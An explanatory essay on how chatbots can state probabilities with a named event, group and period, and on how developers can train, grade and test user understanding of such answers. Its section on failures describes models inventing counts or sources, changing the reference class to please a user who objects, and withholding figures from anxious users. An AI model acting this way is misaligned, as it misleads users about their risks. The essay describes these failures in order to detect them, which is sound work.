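For readers who take a probability as a credence (see Section 1), "I am 30% confident that it will rain at your home tomorrow" is already complete, so they don't need the rewrite. They lose little by reading the longer sentence, though, since anyone can turn 3 in 10 back into 30%. Readers who don't think in credences gain more, because they learn from the count how often rain follows forecasts like this one.

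As the objection shows, the template can go wrong because a credence can take account of all the information the model has about a user, including details that the people in the counted class don't share. Suppose 9 of every 100 patients over 70 in the records had complications, and a model raises this to 12% because the user has diabetes. It would be false to write "12 of every 100 patients over 70 have a complication", because the count was 9. The model should report the 9 as a count, and give the 12% as its own estimate only if it has a sound basis for it.

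### When to shorten the sentence or leave out the number

A short form is enough when every likely misreading leads to the same decision. For the one-hour errand in Section 2, "30% chance of rain at your home this afternoon, 70% chance it stays dry" would do. It keeps the place and the chance of no rain, the two additions with the best support in the rain experiments. Someone planning an outdoor wedding needs the full sentence, because they would plan differently for rain that lasts 30% of the afternoon than for rain that falls on 30% of such afternoons.

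One statement of the class can also cover several figures. In a table headed "Pregnancies among 100 women in the first year of use", each method needs only a number. In a conversation, the chatbot can later say "that 9 in 100" if the full sentence is still nearby and the class hasn't changed. If the user then asks about her father, who is 60, the chatbot has to name the new class.

The chatbot should give no number in these cases:

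- It has neither data nor a record of similar forecasts. The template would make an invented figure look like a count.
- The user hasn't defined the event. "Will my mole be OK?" could be about cancer, a scar or whether the mole will grow back, so the chatbot should first ask which.
- The only figure comes from a class that clearly excludes the user, such as adults when the patient is a child. The chatbot can say that the evidence covers only adults.
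- The number wouldn't change what the user should do, as in an emergency.
- Nobody has checked how often answers with a given confidence score are correct. The chatbot can give the reason for its doubt instead, for example that two sources disagree about a date.

The choice of verb matters more when a sentence gives no number. Ripberger and colleagues report that people tend to think of the most extreme outcome when asked what "can" happen, and of likelier outcomes when asked what "will" happen. "Recovery can take six months" may therefore describe the slowest recovery on record, and a user could plan for six months when most patients need six weeks. If the chatbot has only a rough estimate of the typical recovery time, "Most people recover within about two months, but a few take much longer" is more useful.

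## Making a model do this reliably

A person with a source and a few minutes can write a sentence that makes clear what a probability refers to. A chatbot has to do this whenever a user asks about a risk, including on subjects its developer never considered. The developer can instruct the model, show it examples or train it further, but first needs to know what the model's maker has already trained it to do.

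### What model makers ask for now

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asked models to express uncertainty whenever this would, or should, affect what the user does. By default, it wanted them to use conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them.

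These rules about uncertainty don't cover what a probability refers to. They list both gaps in the model's knowledge and future events that nobody can be sure of as causes of uncertainty, and offer the same phrases for both. The default against percentages applies to the model's own uncertainty, so on a literal reading a chatbot may still quote a trial's "9 in 100 patients". But a model trained on this default might learn to avoid all figures. The default was also a "guideline", the weakest level of instruction in the Spec, so a developer who wanted figures could override it.

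OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, and OpenAI has retired most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Defaults can change with each revision, so a developer who wants figures should ask for them explicitly.

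Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have and is used in training. The essay *Model Integrity and Character* quotes its standard for calibration, "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning". A model could meet that standard and still write "You have a 30% chance of side effects", which gives the right number but no reference class.

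Even a rule in one of these documents would not guarantee the behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for overall compliance with the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), which used language models to grade 16 models against their makers' published rules, found compliance gaps of up to 20%. If a model followed a rule in 87% of its answers and its lapses were independent, it would follow the rule all five times in a conversation with five probabilities only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50).

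Guidance on interface design is just as general. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) says that systems must tell users when predictions are uncertain or based on incomplete data. An unexplained "85%" beside an answer would arguably meet that requirement, even though users read such scores in at least four ways (see Section 3). Zhao and Xu also warn that adaptive systems can vary unpredictably with context, which is a reason to keep the reference class fixed during a conversation.

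### Instructions and examples

The cheapest method is a written instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer puts before every conversation. It could read:

> When you give the probability of an outcome, name the outcome, the group of cases and the period. Say how many cases had the outcome and how many did not. Take the figure from a source you have opened in this conversation, and name the source. If you have no source, explain what you know without giving a number. If you adjust a figure for the user, give the source's figure first and call yours an estimate. If the user asks again, keep the same group and period. If a new fact calls for a different group, point out the change. Give worried users the same figures as anyone else, unless they ask you not to. Do not use this wording for dates, prices or other numbers that are not probabilities.

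The phrase "opened in this conversation" is there so that software can compare the answer with the source. A developer who has a record of the model's past forecasts can also supply that record as a source.

Instructions alone have done poorly at a related task, getting models to express their uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025), three small models given this instruction added hedges (words such as "possibly"), but the hedges matched the models' measured uncertainty only slightly better than before. Naming a class may be easier, because the model can copy it from a source, whereas to hedge well it must estimate how reliable its own answer is. A developer still has to measure how often the instruction works.

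The prompt can also include worked examples, each with a question and a good answer. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because the right answer is obvious, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The same could happen here. A model probably needs little help to copy "9 in 100 patients over 70" from a table that says exactly that. More useful examples would include:

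- a source that gives a rate but no time window, where the answer points out the gap
- a parent asking about a child when the trial covered only adults, where the answer gives no figure
- a follow-up question about a different person, where the answer names the new class
- a question about a date, where the answer contains no count at all

The examples should also come from several subjects. If they all express probabilities as numbers of patients, the model may refer to patients even in answers about mortgages.

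### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Eikema and colleagues used it to teach models to choose hedges that match how consistent their answers are. Their method has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, such as who directed a particular film.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that don't contradict it. This is the model's confidence in that answer.
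3. Look up the hedge for that confidence. For example, 40–55% is "possible", 55–70% is "likely" and anything above 90% is "certain".
4. Have a second model work the hedge into the answer, or simply add a sentence such as "It is likely" at the end.
5. Train the original model on the hedged answers.

If six of the other nine answers are compatible with the first, the confidence is 67% and the hedge is "likely". Nobody has to supply the correct answers, because the hedge only has to match the model's own consistency.

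To test the result, the researchers compared how certain each answer sounded (D) with the model's confidence in it (C), both on a scale from 0 to 1. For an answer that makes one claim, the score is

F = 1 − |D − C|

A flat statement (D = 1) therefore scores 0.4 if the model's confidence in it is 0.4. The researchers averaged the scores within each of ten confidence bands, then across the bands. A final score of 1 means the hedges match the model's confidence perfectly, and 0.5 means they are unrelated to it. The table shows the results on PopQA, a set of difficult trivia questions.

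| Version of the model | Tülu3 8B | OLMo2 7B | OLMo2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ordinary prompt | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Original, asked to express uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge at the end | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Fine-tuned, hedge worked into the answer | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The improvement carried over to two other sets of trivia questions, where the largest model scored 0.76 and 0.77 with the hedge worked into its answers. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. On a single high-end processor, preparing the training data took 15 hours and training each model took about two and a half hours, so a small company could afford it.

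Answers can score highly and still be bad for lay users. On PopQA, 54% of the largest model's answers with worked-in hedges contained "impossible" or "almost impossible". Asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. This matches the model's confidence, because it gave many different names when asked repeatedly, but the user had never mentioned Elsley. "I don't know" would have been clearer. Eikema and colleagues also warn that their training doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong.

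#### Adding the reference class

These hedges indicate how certain the model's answer is, but they don't specify the reference class. For example, "It is likely that 9% of patients have a complication" expresses some doubt about the figure without telling the reader which patients it covers.

Without changes, the method could also treat a difference in reference class as uncertainty. Suppose a model answers ten times about the operation in Section 4. Five answers give 4%, the rate for all patients, and five give 9%, the rate for patients over 70, but none of them specifies the class. Each answer agrees with four of the other nine and contradicts five, so the method assigns it 44% confidence and the hedge "possible", even though both figures are correct for their classes.

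To train a model to name the class, a developer would have to change the method in several ways. A model's repeated answers can't show which patients a trial counted, so each training question would need a record from a real source, giving the event, class, time window, count and total. The method would then lose its main convenience, that it needs no outside data. The check for contradictions would have to compare classes and time windows before comparing figures. The training data would also need conversations with follow-up questions, and questions whose right answer has no number. Eikema and colleagues tested only short factual questions, so their results can't show how well a model trained this way would do on unfamiliar risks.

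### A checklist for an automatic grader

Whichever method the developer uses, another language model can grade the answers if it has the conversation and the sources. Suppose the chatbot has told the 74-year-old woman in Section 4 that 9 in 100 patients over 70 have a serious complication within 30 days of the operation. Later she asks about her risk again, and it writes: "Your risk of a serious complication is about 9 in 100 patients, according to the hospital's records." A grader could score this second answer as follows:

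| Check | Question for the grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event named | Does the answer specify what has to happen? | Pass: a serious complication |
| Class named | Does it specify which cases the figure counts? | Fail: "patients" leaves out "over 70" |
| Window named | Does it give the period? | Fail: no mention of 30 days |
| Source real | Does the source exist and contain this figure? | Pass: the records show 180 of 2,000 |
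| Same class kept | Does the class match earlier answers, or does the answer point out the change? | Fail: the class was "patients over 70" |

The answer scores 2 out of 5. Its number is right for this user, but the sentence is false as written, because the rate for all patients is 4 in 100. Adding "over 70" and "within 30 days" would raise the score to 5.

An answer that fails the source check should fail outright, whatever its total score. An invented figure with a clear event, class and window could still score 4, and it would be more dangerous than the answer above because it looks so well supported. The grader also has to skip answers that rightly contain no probability, or the developer will reward the model for adding numbers.

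Graders make mistakes too. When Eikema and colleagues used GPT-5 to detect contradictions, its judgements matched their own on 92 of 100 pairs of answers. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers have an invented source, and a grader is right about 92% of the answers that have one and 92% of those that don't. It will flag 46 of the 50 answers with invented sources, along with 76 of the other 950. Only 46 of the 122 flagged answers, or 38%, will have an invented source, so a person should check the flagged answers before the developer changes the model.

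### Failures to look for

A model that has learned the sentence template from Section 7 may turn its own rough guess of 30% into "3 of every 10 patients", or even invent a trial with 1,200 participants. The developer can test for invented denominators by asking the model about risks for which it has no source and recording how often it gives a count anyway. OpenAI's 2025 Spec ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, even if the wrong answer is hedged, and the same order makes sense here.

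The class can also shift when the user asks again. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT drops older parts of a conversation that has become too long to process, and these could include the sentence that named the class. The developer can prevent this by storing the class separately and giving it to the model with each new question. The chatbot could also change the class to please the user. If the 74-year-old objects that 9 in 100 sounds high, it could switch to the 4 in 100 for all patients. The new answer could pass the first four checks, and only a comparison with the earlier answer would reveal the problem. In its rules against flattery, OpenAI asks models not to change the facts in an answer to suit the user's view. A simple test is to ask the same question neutrally, then with "surely it's lower than that", and compare the classes in the two answers.

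Stock phrases are harder for a grader to catch. "In 100 cases like yours" has the form of a reference class, but it would fit a question about surgery, rain or a court case, so it doesn't tell the user which cases are being counted. A developer can list the reference-class phrases a model uses most often and check whether any recur across unrelated subjects. The developer can also use the list to check whether the model has started attaching counts to prices and dates.

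Finally, a model may withhold a figure from a user who seems anxious. It might tell a patient who says she is terrified of her operation, "Try not to worry, most people do well", but give a calmer patient the figure of 9 in 100. OpenAI's 2025 Spec rules out white lies, and it treats deliberately leaving out information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. In one example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. OpenAI marks the reply "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a violation, because the model is lying to reduce his anxiety.

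Expecting a side effect can help cause it (see Section 7), so there is some case for withholding figures. But the chatbot can mention the patients who have no problems, or ask whether the user wants figures, without deciding for her. To check that fear doesn't change the figures, the developer can send each question with and without a sentence expressing fear. The tone may differ, but the figure and its reference class should be the same.

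### Why a general notice is no substitute

Putting a warning on the screen would be much easier than changing the answers. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far warnings can help in an experiment with 500 people. One group saw only a standard disclaimer. The other four read cards about the risks of language models. The cards were either general or specific to health, and either did or didn't explain why the risks arise. Everyone then went through the same five prepared chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and loneliness.

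The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information by 0.45 standard deviations compared with the disclaimer, and health-specific cards lowered it further. This may be useful, because among people who saw only the disclaimer, those with the least understanding of language models trusted them most. But the cards did not make people more confident overall about when to rely on a chatbot. Compared with the disclaimer, confidence was higher among people who knew more about AI and lower among people who enjoy analytical thinking less.

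Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt about these decisions, so we don't know whether the decisions got better or worse. The cards may have made some people rightly less sure of themselves. Even so, a warning applies equally to every answer, whether the figure comes from hospital records or has no source. It also can't supply a missing reference class, so a user may trust "a 30% chance of side effects" less and still not know what it is 30% of.

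## Testing whether users understood

Software can check whether an answer names its reference class (see Section 8), but finding out whether readers understood it requires testing them. A comprehension test checks what a reader took a probability to mean. Asking people whether they trusted the answer or found it clear doesn't measure their understanding, though it is easier.

### Why ratings of trust and clarity fall short

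People who misread a percentage rarely know it. A patient who thinks "a 30% chance of side effects" means that 30% of her doses will cause them will still say that the sentence was clear. Even if every reader calls an answer clear, they may all have misread it in the same way.

People can find a wrong explanation clearer than the correct one. In *Not as gloomy as we thought*, Juanchich and Sirota asked 92 Americans to rate five explanations of "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". Participants found the correct explanation, that it rains on 30% of days like tomorrow, the hardest to grasp. They found it much easier to grasp two wrong ones, that it will rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the region. Developers of a weather app who chose an explanation by asking users "Was this clear?" would probably choose a wrong one.

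Trust ratings can hide differences in how people use an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer eight hard medical questions using prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of the AI's uncertainty. The other three saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of its reasoning or for each word. All four groups reported similar confidence in the AI's answers, and their ratings of the system afterwards didn't differ significantly. But people who saw scores for each word agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw none, and people who saw scores for each step did fewer web searches and were less likely to open links. The researchers didn't ask participants what they thought the scores meant, and records of behaviour can't replace a comprehension test.

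### Open questions and teach-back

The simplest test is an open question, such as "What does a 30% chance of rain tomorrow mean?" It doesn't suggest any answers, so it can reveal unexpected misreadings. But most people restate the number, for example as "rain is unlikely". *Not as gloomy as we thought* cites an experiment by Joslyn's group in which only 23 of 169 answers identified the uncertain event. The other 146 weren't wrong, but the researchers couldn't score them.

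In teach-back, a method from health care, people explain what they have been told in their own words. A tester could say, "Your brother is about to start this drug. What would you tell him about feeling sick?" If the reader replies that the brother has a 30% chance of it, the tester can ask, "30% of what?" Being able to follow up like this is the main advantage of teach-back over a written question.

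A reader can still repeat "3 of every 10 adults" without understanding it, so the tester should also ask what might happen to ten friends who took the drug. Scoring the replies takes time and practice. In *UnexpectedParrots* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026), four researchers rated written criticisms of a questionnaire. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.48 in the third round of practice and 0.77 in the fourth. Teach-back is therefore best used with perhaps 10 to 20 people to find out which misreadings exist, before a larger test measures how common they are.

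### Multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions are quick to score and require everyone to choose a meaning. A typical item, from the five-city survey in Section 2, offered the time, region and days readings. The item's writer must be sure which answer is correct, which can be difficult. *The Met Office Weather Game* (Stephens, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2019) cites an Australian survey in which 79% of the public but only 55% of weather forecasters chose the official answer.

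The wording of the options also affects the score. Juanchich and Sirota suspected that people avoid "days like tomorrow" because it is hard to picture, even if they understand the forecast. In their first study, 92 participants rated how easy each explanation was to understand and imagine, and how useful and correct it was. On a combined ease scale from 1 to 5.5, "days like tomorrow" scored 1.4 points below the time reading and 1.1 below the region reading. About a third of participants called it absolutely incomprehensible. It also came last for usefulness and correctness.

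The researchers wrote another correct option, that it will rain "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". The ensemble is the set of computer simulations behind the forecast. This option scored half a point higher for ease than "days like tomorrow", but lower than the time and region readings.

People who found "days like tomorrow" easier to understand also thought it more correct. Juanchich and Sirota conclude that people treat ease as a sign that an explanation is right. But the same people gave all the ratings in one sitting, so they may instead have rated an explanation as harder to understand because they thought it was wrong.

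In the second study, 114 Americans read a forecast of a 30% chance of rain in their state and answered questions about it. One question asked what the forecast usually means and included the new correct option among the answers. Another asked which of several statements was absolutely true.

| Reading | Usual meaning of the forecast | What is absolutely true |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% (30% of the ensemble) | 73% (it may not rain at all) |
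| Region | 20% | 17.5% (rain is certain, but not where) |
| Time | 10% | 7% (rain is certain, but not when) |
| Other | 12% | 3% |

Excluding "other" answers, 67% chose the correct meaning. An earlier survey of 339 people from the same online marketplace offered "days like tomorrow" instead, and 53% chose the correct meaning. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.009), but the two groups took part in separate studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

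The pilot study mentioned in Section 7 gives a stronger reason for doubt, since only 60% of its participants matched the new option to simulations and 29% matched it to forecasters. If the people who chose that option in the second study understood it at the same rate, about 40% of participants both chose it and understood it (0.67 × 0.60). The same calculation for "days like tomorrow", which 69% of the pilot group understood, gives 37% (0.53 × 0.69). This check is rough, because people who choose an option may understand it better than people who don't. But much of the improvement could have come from people who chose the right answer while misunderstanding what it meant.

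Juanchich and Sirota also left a third question out of their analysis. It asked whether the forecast meant rain for a third of the day, rain in 3 cities out of 10, or a 3 in 10 chance of rain at one specific place. Answers to it barely correlated with answers to the other two (0.05 and −0.11), so they decided it wasn't measuring the same thing. They may have been right, but it was the only question whose correct answer mentioned a particular place. It may have measured whether people understood the event (rain here or rain somewhere), which is different from understanding the class (see Section 1).

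Participants in both studies were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They were younger and better educated than Americans in general, so the public might do worse. But asking about a whole state may have made the region reading more common than usual.

### Questions about consequences

The question "Could it stay dry all day tomorrow?" tests whether users understood a 30% chance of rain without asking them for a definition. Someone who understood the forecast should say yes, while someone who thinks it will rain for 30% of the day should say no. The question is also close to what users need to know. Juanchich and Sirota's second question was of this kind, and 73% of participants answered it correctly, which is the most encouraging result in their study.

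Some of those answers were probably guesses. If everyone who didn't know chose at random among the three main options, a score of 73% would mean that only about 60% knew. Reading the options may also have helped some people answer correctly by prompting them to consider that the rain itself might be uncertain.

A correct answer to a consequence question doesn't show that the reader knows the reference class. Someone who thinks that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expect rain will also say that it could stay dry. Consequence questions are good at catching people who think the outcome is certain, but testers also need a multiple-choice or teach-back question to catch other mistakes.

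### Decision tasks

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, tested forecasts with an online game. According to Stephens and colleagues, 8,220 people finished it. Players helped an ice-cream seller pick the three shifts when rain was least likely, then rated how sure they were about each one. Each player saw the forecast in one of nine formats, chosen at random. These included a weather symbol alone, a low, medium or high rating, and a percentage.

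The game then decided whether it rained, using the probability in the forecast, and gave the player a score:

S = 100 × (0.25 − (x − C)²)

Here C is the chance of rain the player stated, and x is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. A player who said 80% gained 21 points if it rained and lost 39 if it stayed dry. If the real chance was 80%, that answer earned an average of 9 points. Claiming to be certain of rain would have earned an average of only 5, with a gain of 25 points if it rained and a loss of 75 if it didn't. Players therefore did best on average by stating the probability they believed.

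Players who saw a percentage generally chose better shifts than those who saw only a symbol or a rating. The symbols could also mislead. When one shift had a 90% chance of drizzle and another a 70% chance of heavy showers, many players seemed to think the heavy rain was more likely. Among players shown a percentage, 86% of those with degrees made all four choices correctly, compared with 69% of those with only GCSEs, the exams taken in England at about 16.

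These results show that people can use percentages to compare options, but not that they know what the percentages refer to. Someone who thinks 30% means rain for 30% of the shift would pick the same shifts as someone who understands the figure, and could copy "30%" into the second answer. Players had also chosen to take part and had no real money at stake.

The second question was confusing because it asked how sure players were that it would *not* rain, but the scale ran from certain that it wouldn't rain to certain that it would. Stephens and colleagues estimate that about 15% of players gave the opposite of the number they meant.

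A better decision task makes the correct reading and the misreading lead to different choices. For example, suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain at a reader's house tomorrow. She can paint her fence tomorrow and lose £100 of work if it rains at all, or pay £50 to have it done under cover. If she correctly takes 30% to mean that it rains on 30% of days with this forecast, painting tomorrow costs £30 on average and is the better choice. If she thinks it will rain for 30% of the day, she will expect rain for certain and should pay the £50. Some people who understand the forecast will still pay because they dislike risk, so the tester should also ask for their reasons.

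### Scoring readers' own forecasts

Another approach is to judge an answer by the forecasts people make after reading it. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, call a model linguistically calibrated if its answers lead readers to make calibrated forecasts. The test has four steps:

1. The model writes a paragraph on a subject, including how sure it is of its claims.
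2. A reader gets a related question, such as which gene most often causes a disease.
3. The reader gives a probability to each possible answer.
4. The researchers check whether readers' favourite answers are correct as often as those probabilities imply.

Band and colleagues also used this idea to train a small model, Llama 2 7B. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 70% gave a reward of −0.36 and 10% gave −2.30. People who read the trained model's answers made better-calibrated forecasts than people who read answers from a version trained only to be factually accurate, and both groups were correct about equally often.

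This method tests whether readers pick up a model's confidence, which checking the model's own numbers can't show. But it reveals little about whether they understand the reference class. Band and colleagues told readers to ignore what they already knew, and treat reading as a fairly easy task of extracting answers and probabilities from the text. A reader can score well by copying "30%" from the answer into her forecast without knowing what the 30% refers to.

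To test whether a user understood a probability, the tester should ask for one that the answer doesn't state directly. Suppose a chatbot gives a 30% chance of rain at a user's home, and the tester asks her how likely her home is to stay dry all day. If she understood, she will say 70%. If she thinks it will rain for 30% of the day, she will say 0%. With calibrated forecasts, answers of 70% get an average Brier score of 0.21 and answers of 0% get 0.70 (lower is better). The tester should score the chatbot's own forecasts too, because a user who understands a bad forecast can also score badly.

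### A worked test

Suppose a company is deciding whether its chatbot should replace "You have a 30% chance of feeling sick in the first month" with "About 3 of every 10 adults who start this drug feel sick at least once in the first month, and the other 7 do not." The new version might not be better. Stephens and colleagues cite research in which people understood weather forecasts better as percentages than as frequencies, even when the frequencies specified what was being counted, such as computer models.

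The company first does a few teach-back interviews to collect misreadings. It can add those from earlier studies, such as the Berlin survey in Section 2. If it were testing a confidence score, it could use the conflicting readings that Warren and colleagues found. It then turns the misreadings into options:

| Option | What the reader thinks 30% refers to |
|---|---|
| Most people who take the drug don't feel sick. | Patients (correct) |
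| Everyone who takes the drug feels sick on some days. | Days |
| Everyone who takes the drug feels slightly sick. | Severity |
| Most doctors think the drug won't make you sick. | Doctors' opinions |

The question should also include a "something else" option with space to explain. The correct option doesn't repeat "3 of every 10 adults", so people who saw the new version can't choose it just by matching the words. About 100 other people rate how easy each option is to understand and picture, and the company rewrites any that stand out. Otherwise the test could repeat the problem with "days like tomorrow".

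The consequence question is "Asha takes this drug every day for a month. How likely is she to get through the month without feeling sick?" The choices are "impossible", "possible but unlikely", "more likely than not" and "certain", and the third is correct. This question comes before the multiple-choice question, whose options could suggest answers that readers hadn't thought of. The chatbot's answer stays on the screen throughout, as it would in a real conversation.

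The company randomly shows each participant one version and decides in advance that a participant passes only by answering both questions correctly. Suppose it expects 50% to pass with the current wording and wants to be able to detect a rise to 65%. With a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size), each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 166

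A slightly more cautious formula gives 170. Detecting a rise to only 60% would take about 390 people per group. The company has to recruit extra people because some will fail screening or attention checks. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded 83 of their 275 recruits for this reason. At that rate, the company should recruit about 245 people per group to end up with 170.

Suppose 85 of 170 people pass with the current wording and 111 of 170 pass with the new one. The rise is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 26. This would be good evidence that the new sentence as a whole works better, but it wouldn't show whether the named class, the count or the mention of the other 7 made the difference. Testing that would require more groups, each shown the current wording with only one of these changes.

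If most of the remaining wrong answers are about severity, the company should clarify the event in the sentence rather than the class. Older people in Berlin misread a side-effect risk far more often than younger people, so the company should also recruit enough older participants to analyse separately. It would need about 170 of them in each group for the same statistical power.

### How far simulated readers can help

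Using language models to simulate readers is much cheaper than recruiting people, and seems most useful for finding faults in the test itself. Hazra and colleagues built a tool that gives a draft questionnaire to 50 simulated participants with different backgrounds and examines their written reasoning for conflicting interpretations. One question asked how often people had come across AI-generated content. Some simulated participants answered "rarely" because they doubted they would recognise it, so their answers reflected their ability to detect such content as well as their exposure to it.

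The researchers compared the tool with a pilot study of six people, only two of whom gave any critical feedback. On a scale from 0 to 3, the tool's criticisms averaged 2.44 for quality and the human ones 1.53. A model that reviewed the questionnaire without simulating anyone scored 2.31, which was not significantly worse than the tool, but it missed 49 worthwhile problems that the tool found. The raters had co-written the paper, and this comparison covered only one questionnaire. When 12 other researchers tried the tool on their own studies, they lowered its severity ratings about four times as often as they raised them.

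Simulated readers are much less reliable for estimating how many people understand an answer. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace participants with models. In the largest, which covered 156 experiments, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A company that tested its new sentence only on simulated readers could easily get a positive result for a change that doesn't help anyone.

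Simulated answers also tend to vary too little, and some studies find that models predict older people's answers less accurately. In a comprehension test, a model may also choose the correct answer where an ordinary reader wouldn't. Researchers have written about "a 30% chance of rain" for decades, so its training data probably includes the correct explanation. Even a new question may not avoid this problem. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research finding that a model gives the same probability phrase a higher number when it treats the statement as true.

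Hullman and colleagues see more promise in combining simulated readers with real ones and correcting for the difference. Suppose a company simulates 1,000 potential users, and 80% of the simulated users pass its test. It then gives the test to 200 of the real people, chosen at random. If 55% of them pass, compared with 79% of their simulated counterparts, the simulation overestimated the pass rate by 24 points, so the corrected estimate for all 1,000 is 56%. This estimate is much more precise than one based on the 200 people alone only if the simulated answers help predict which people will pass.

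### Tests inside a live product

People read more carefully in a study than when they check a phone before leaving the house, so wording that does well in a study still needs testing in the product. The company can randomly give half its users the new wording and ask a small share of both halves one consequence question after an answer. It should randomize by user rather than by answer, so that nobody sees both versions.

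Most people will ignore the question. If 5% reply, getting 170 replies requires asking 3,400 users per group. Those who reply may be more interested or more confident than the rest. This matters most if the new wording changes who replies, so the company should compare reply rates before it compares scores.

The comprehension question must not get in the way of urgent help, and a frightened patient shouldn't be quizzed about her operation. Anyone who answers should then see what the probability refers to, whether or not they were right. Their later answers can't count in the test, because they have been told the correct meaning and other users haven't.

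Usage records can add some evidence. A user who replies "So it'll rain all morning?" has probably misread the forecast, and the company can count such replies for each version. But a user who doesn't reply may or may not have understood, and a thumbs-up, like a high clarity rating, can come from someone who misunderstood.

A test result applies only to the sentence that the test participants read. If a new model drops "who start this drug" or changes "at least once" to "sometimes", the company has to test the new sentence, even if the figure is the same.
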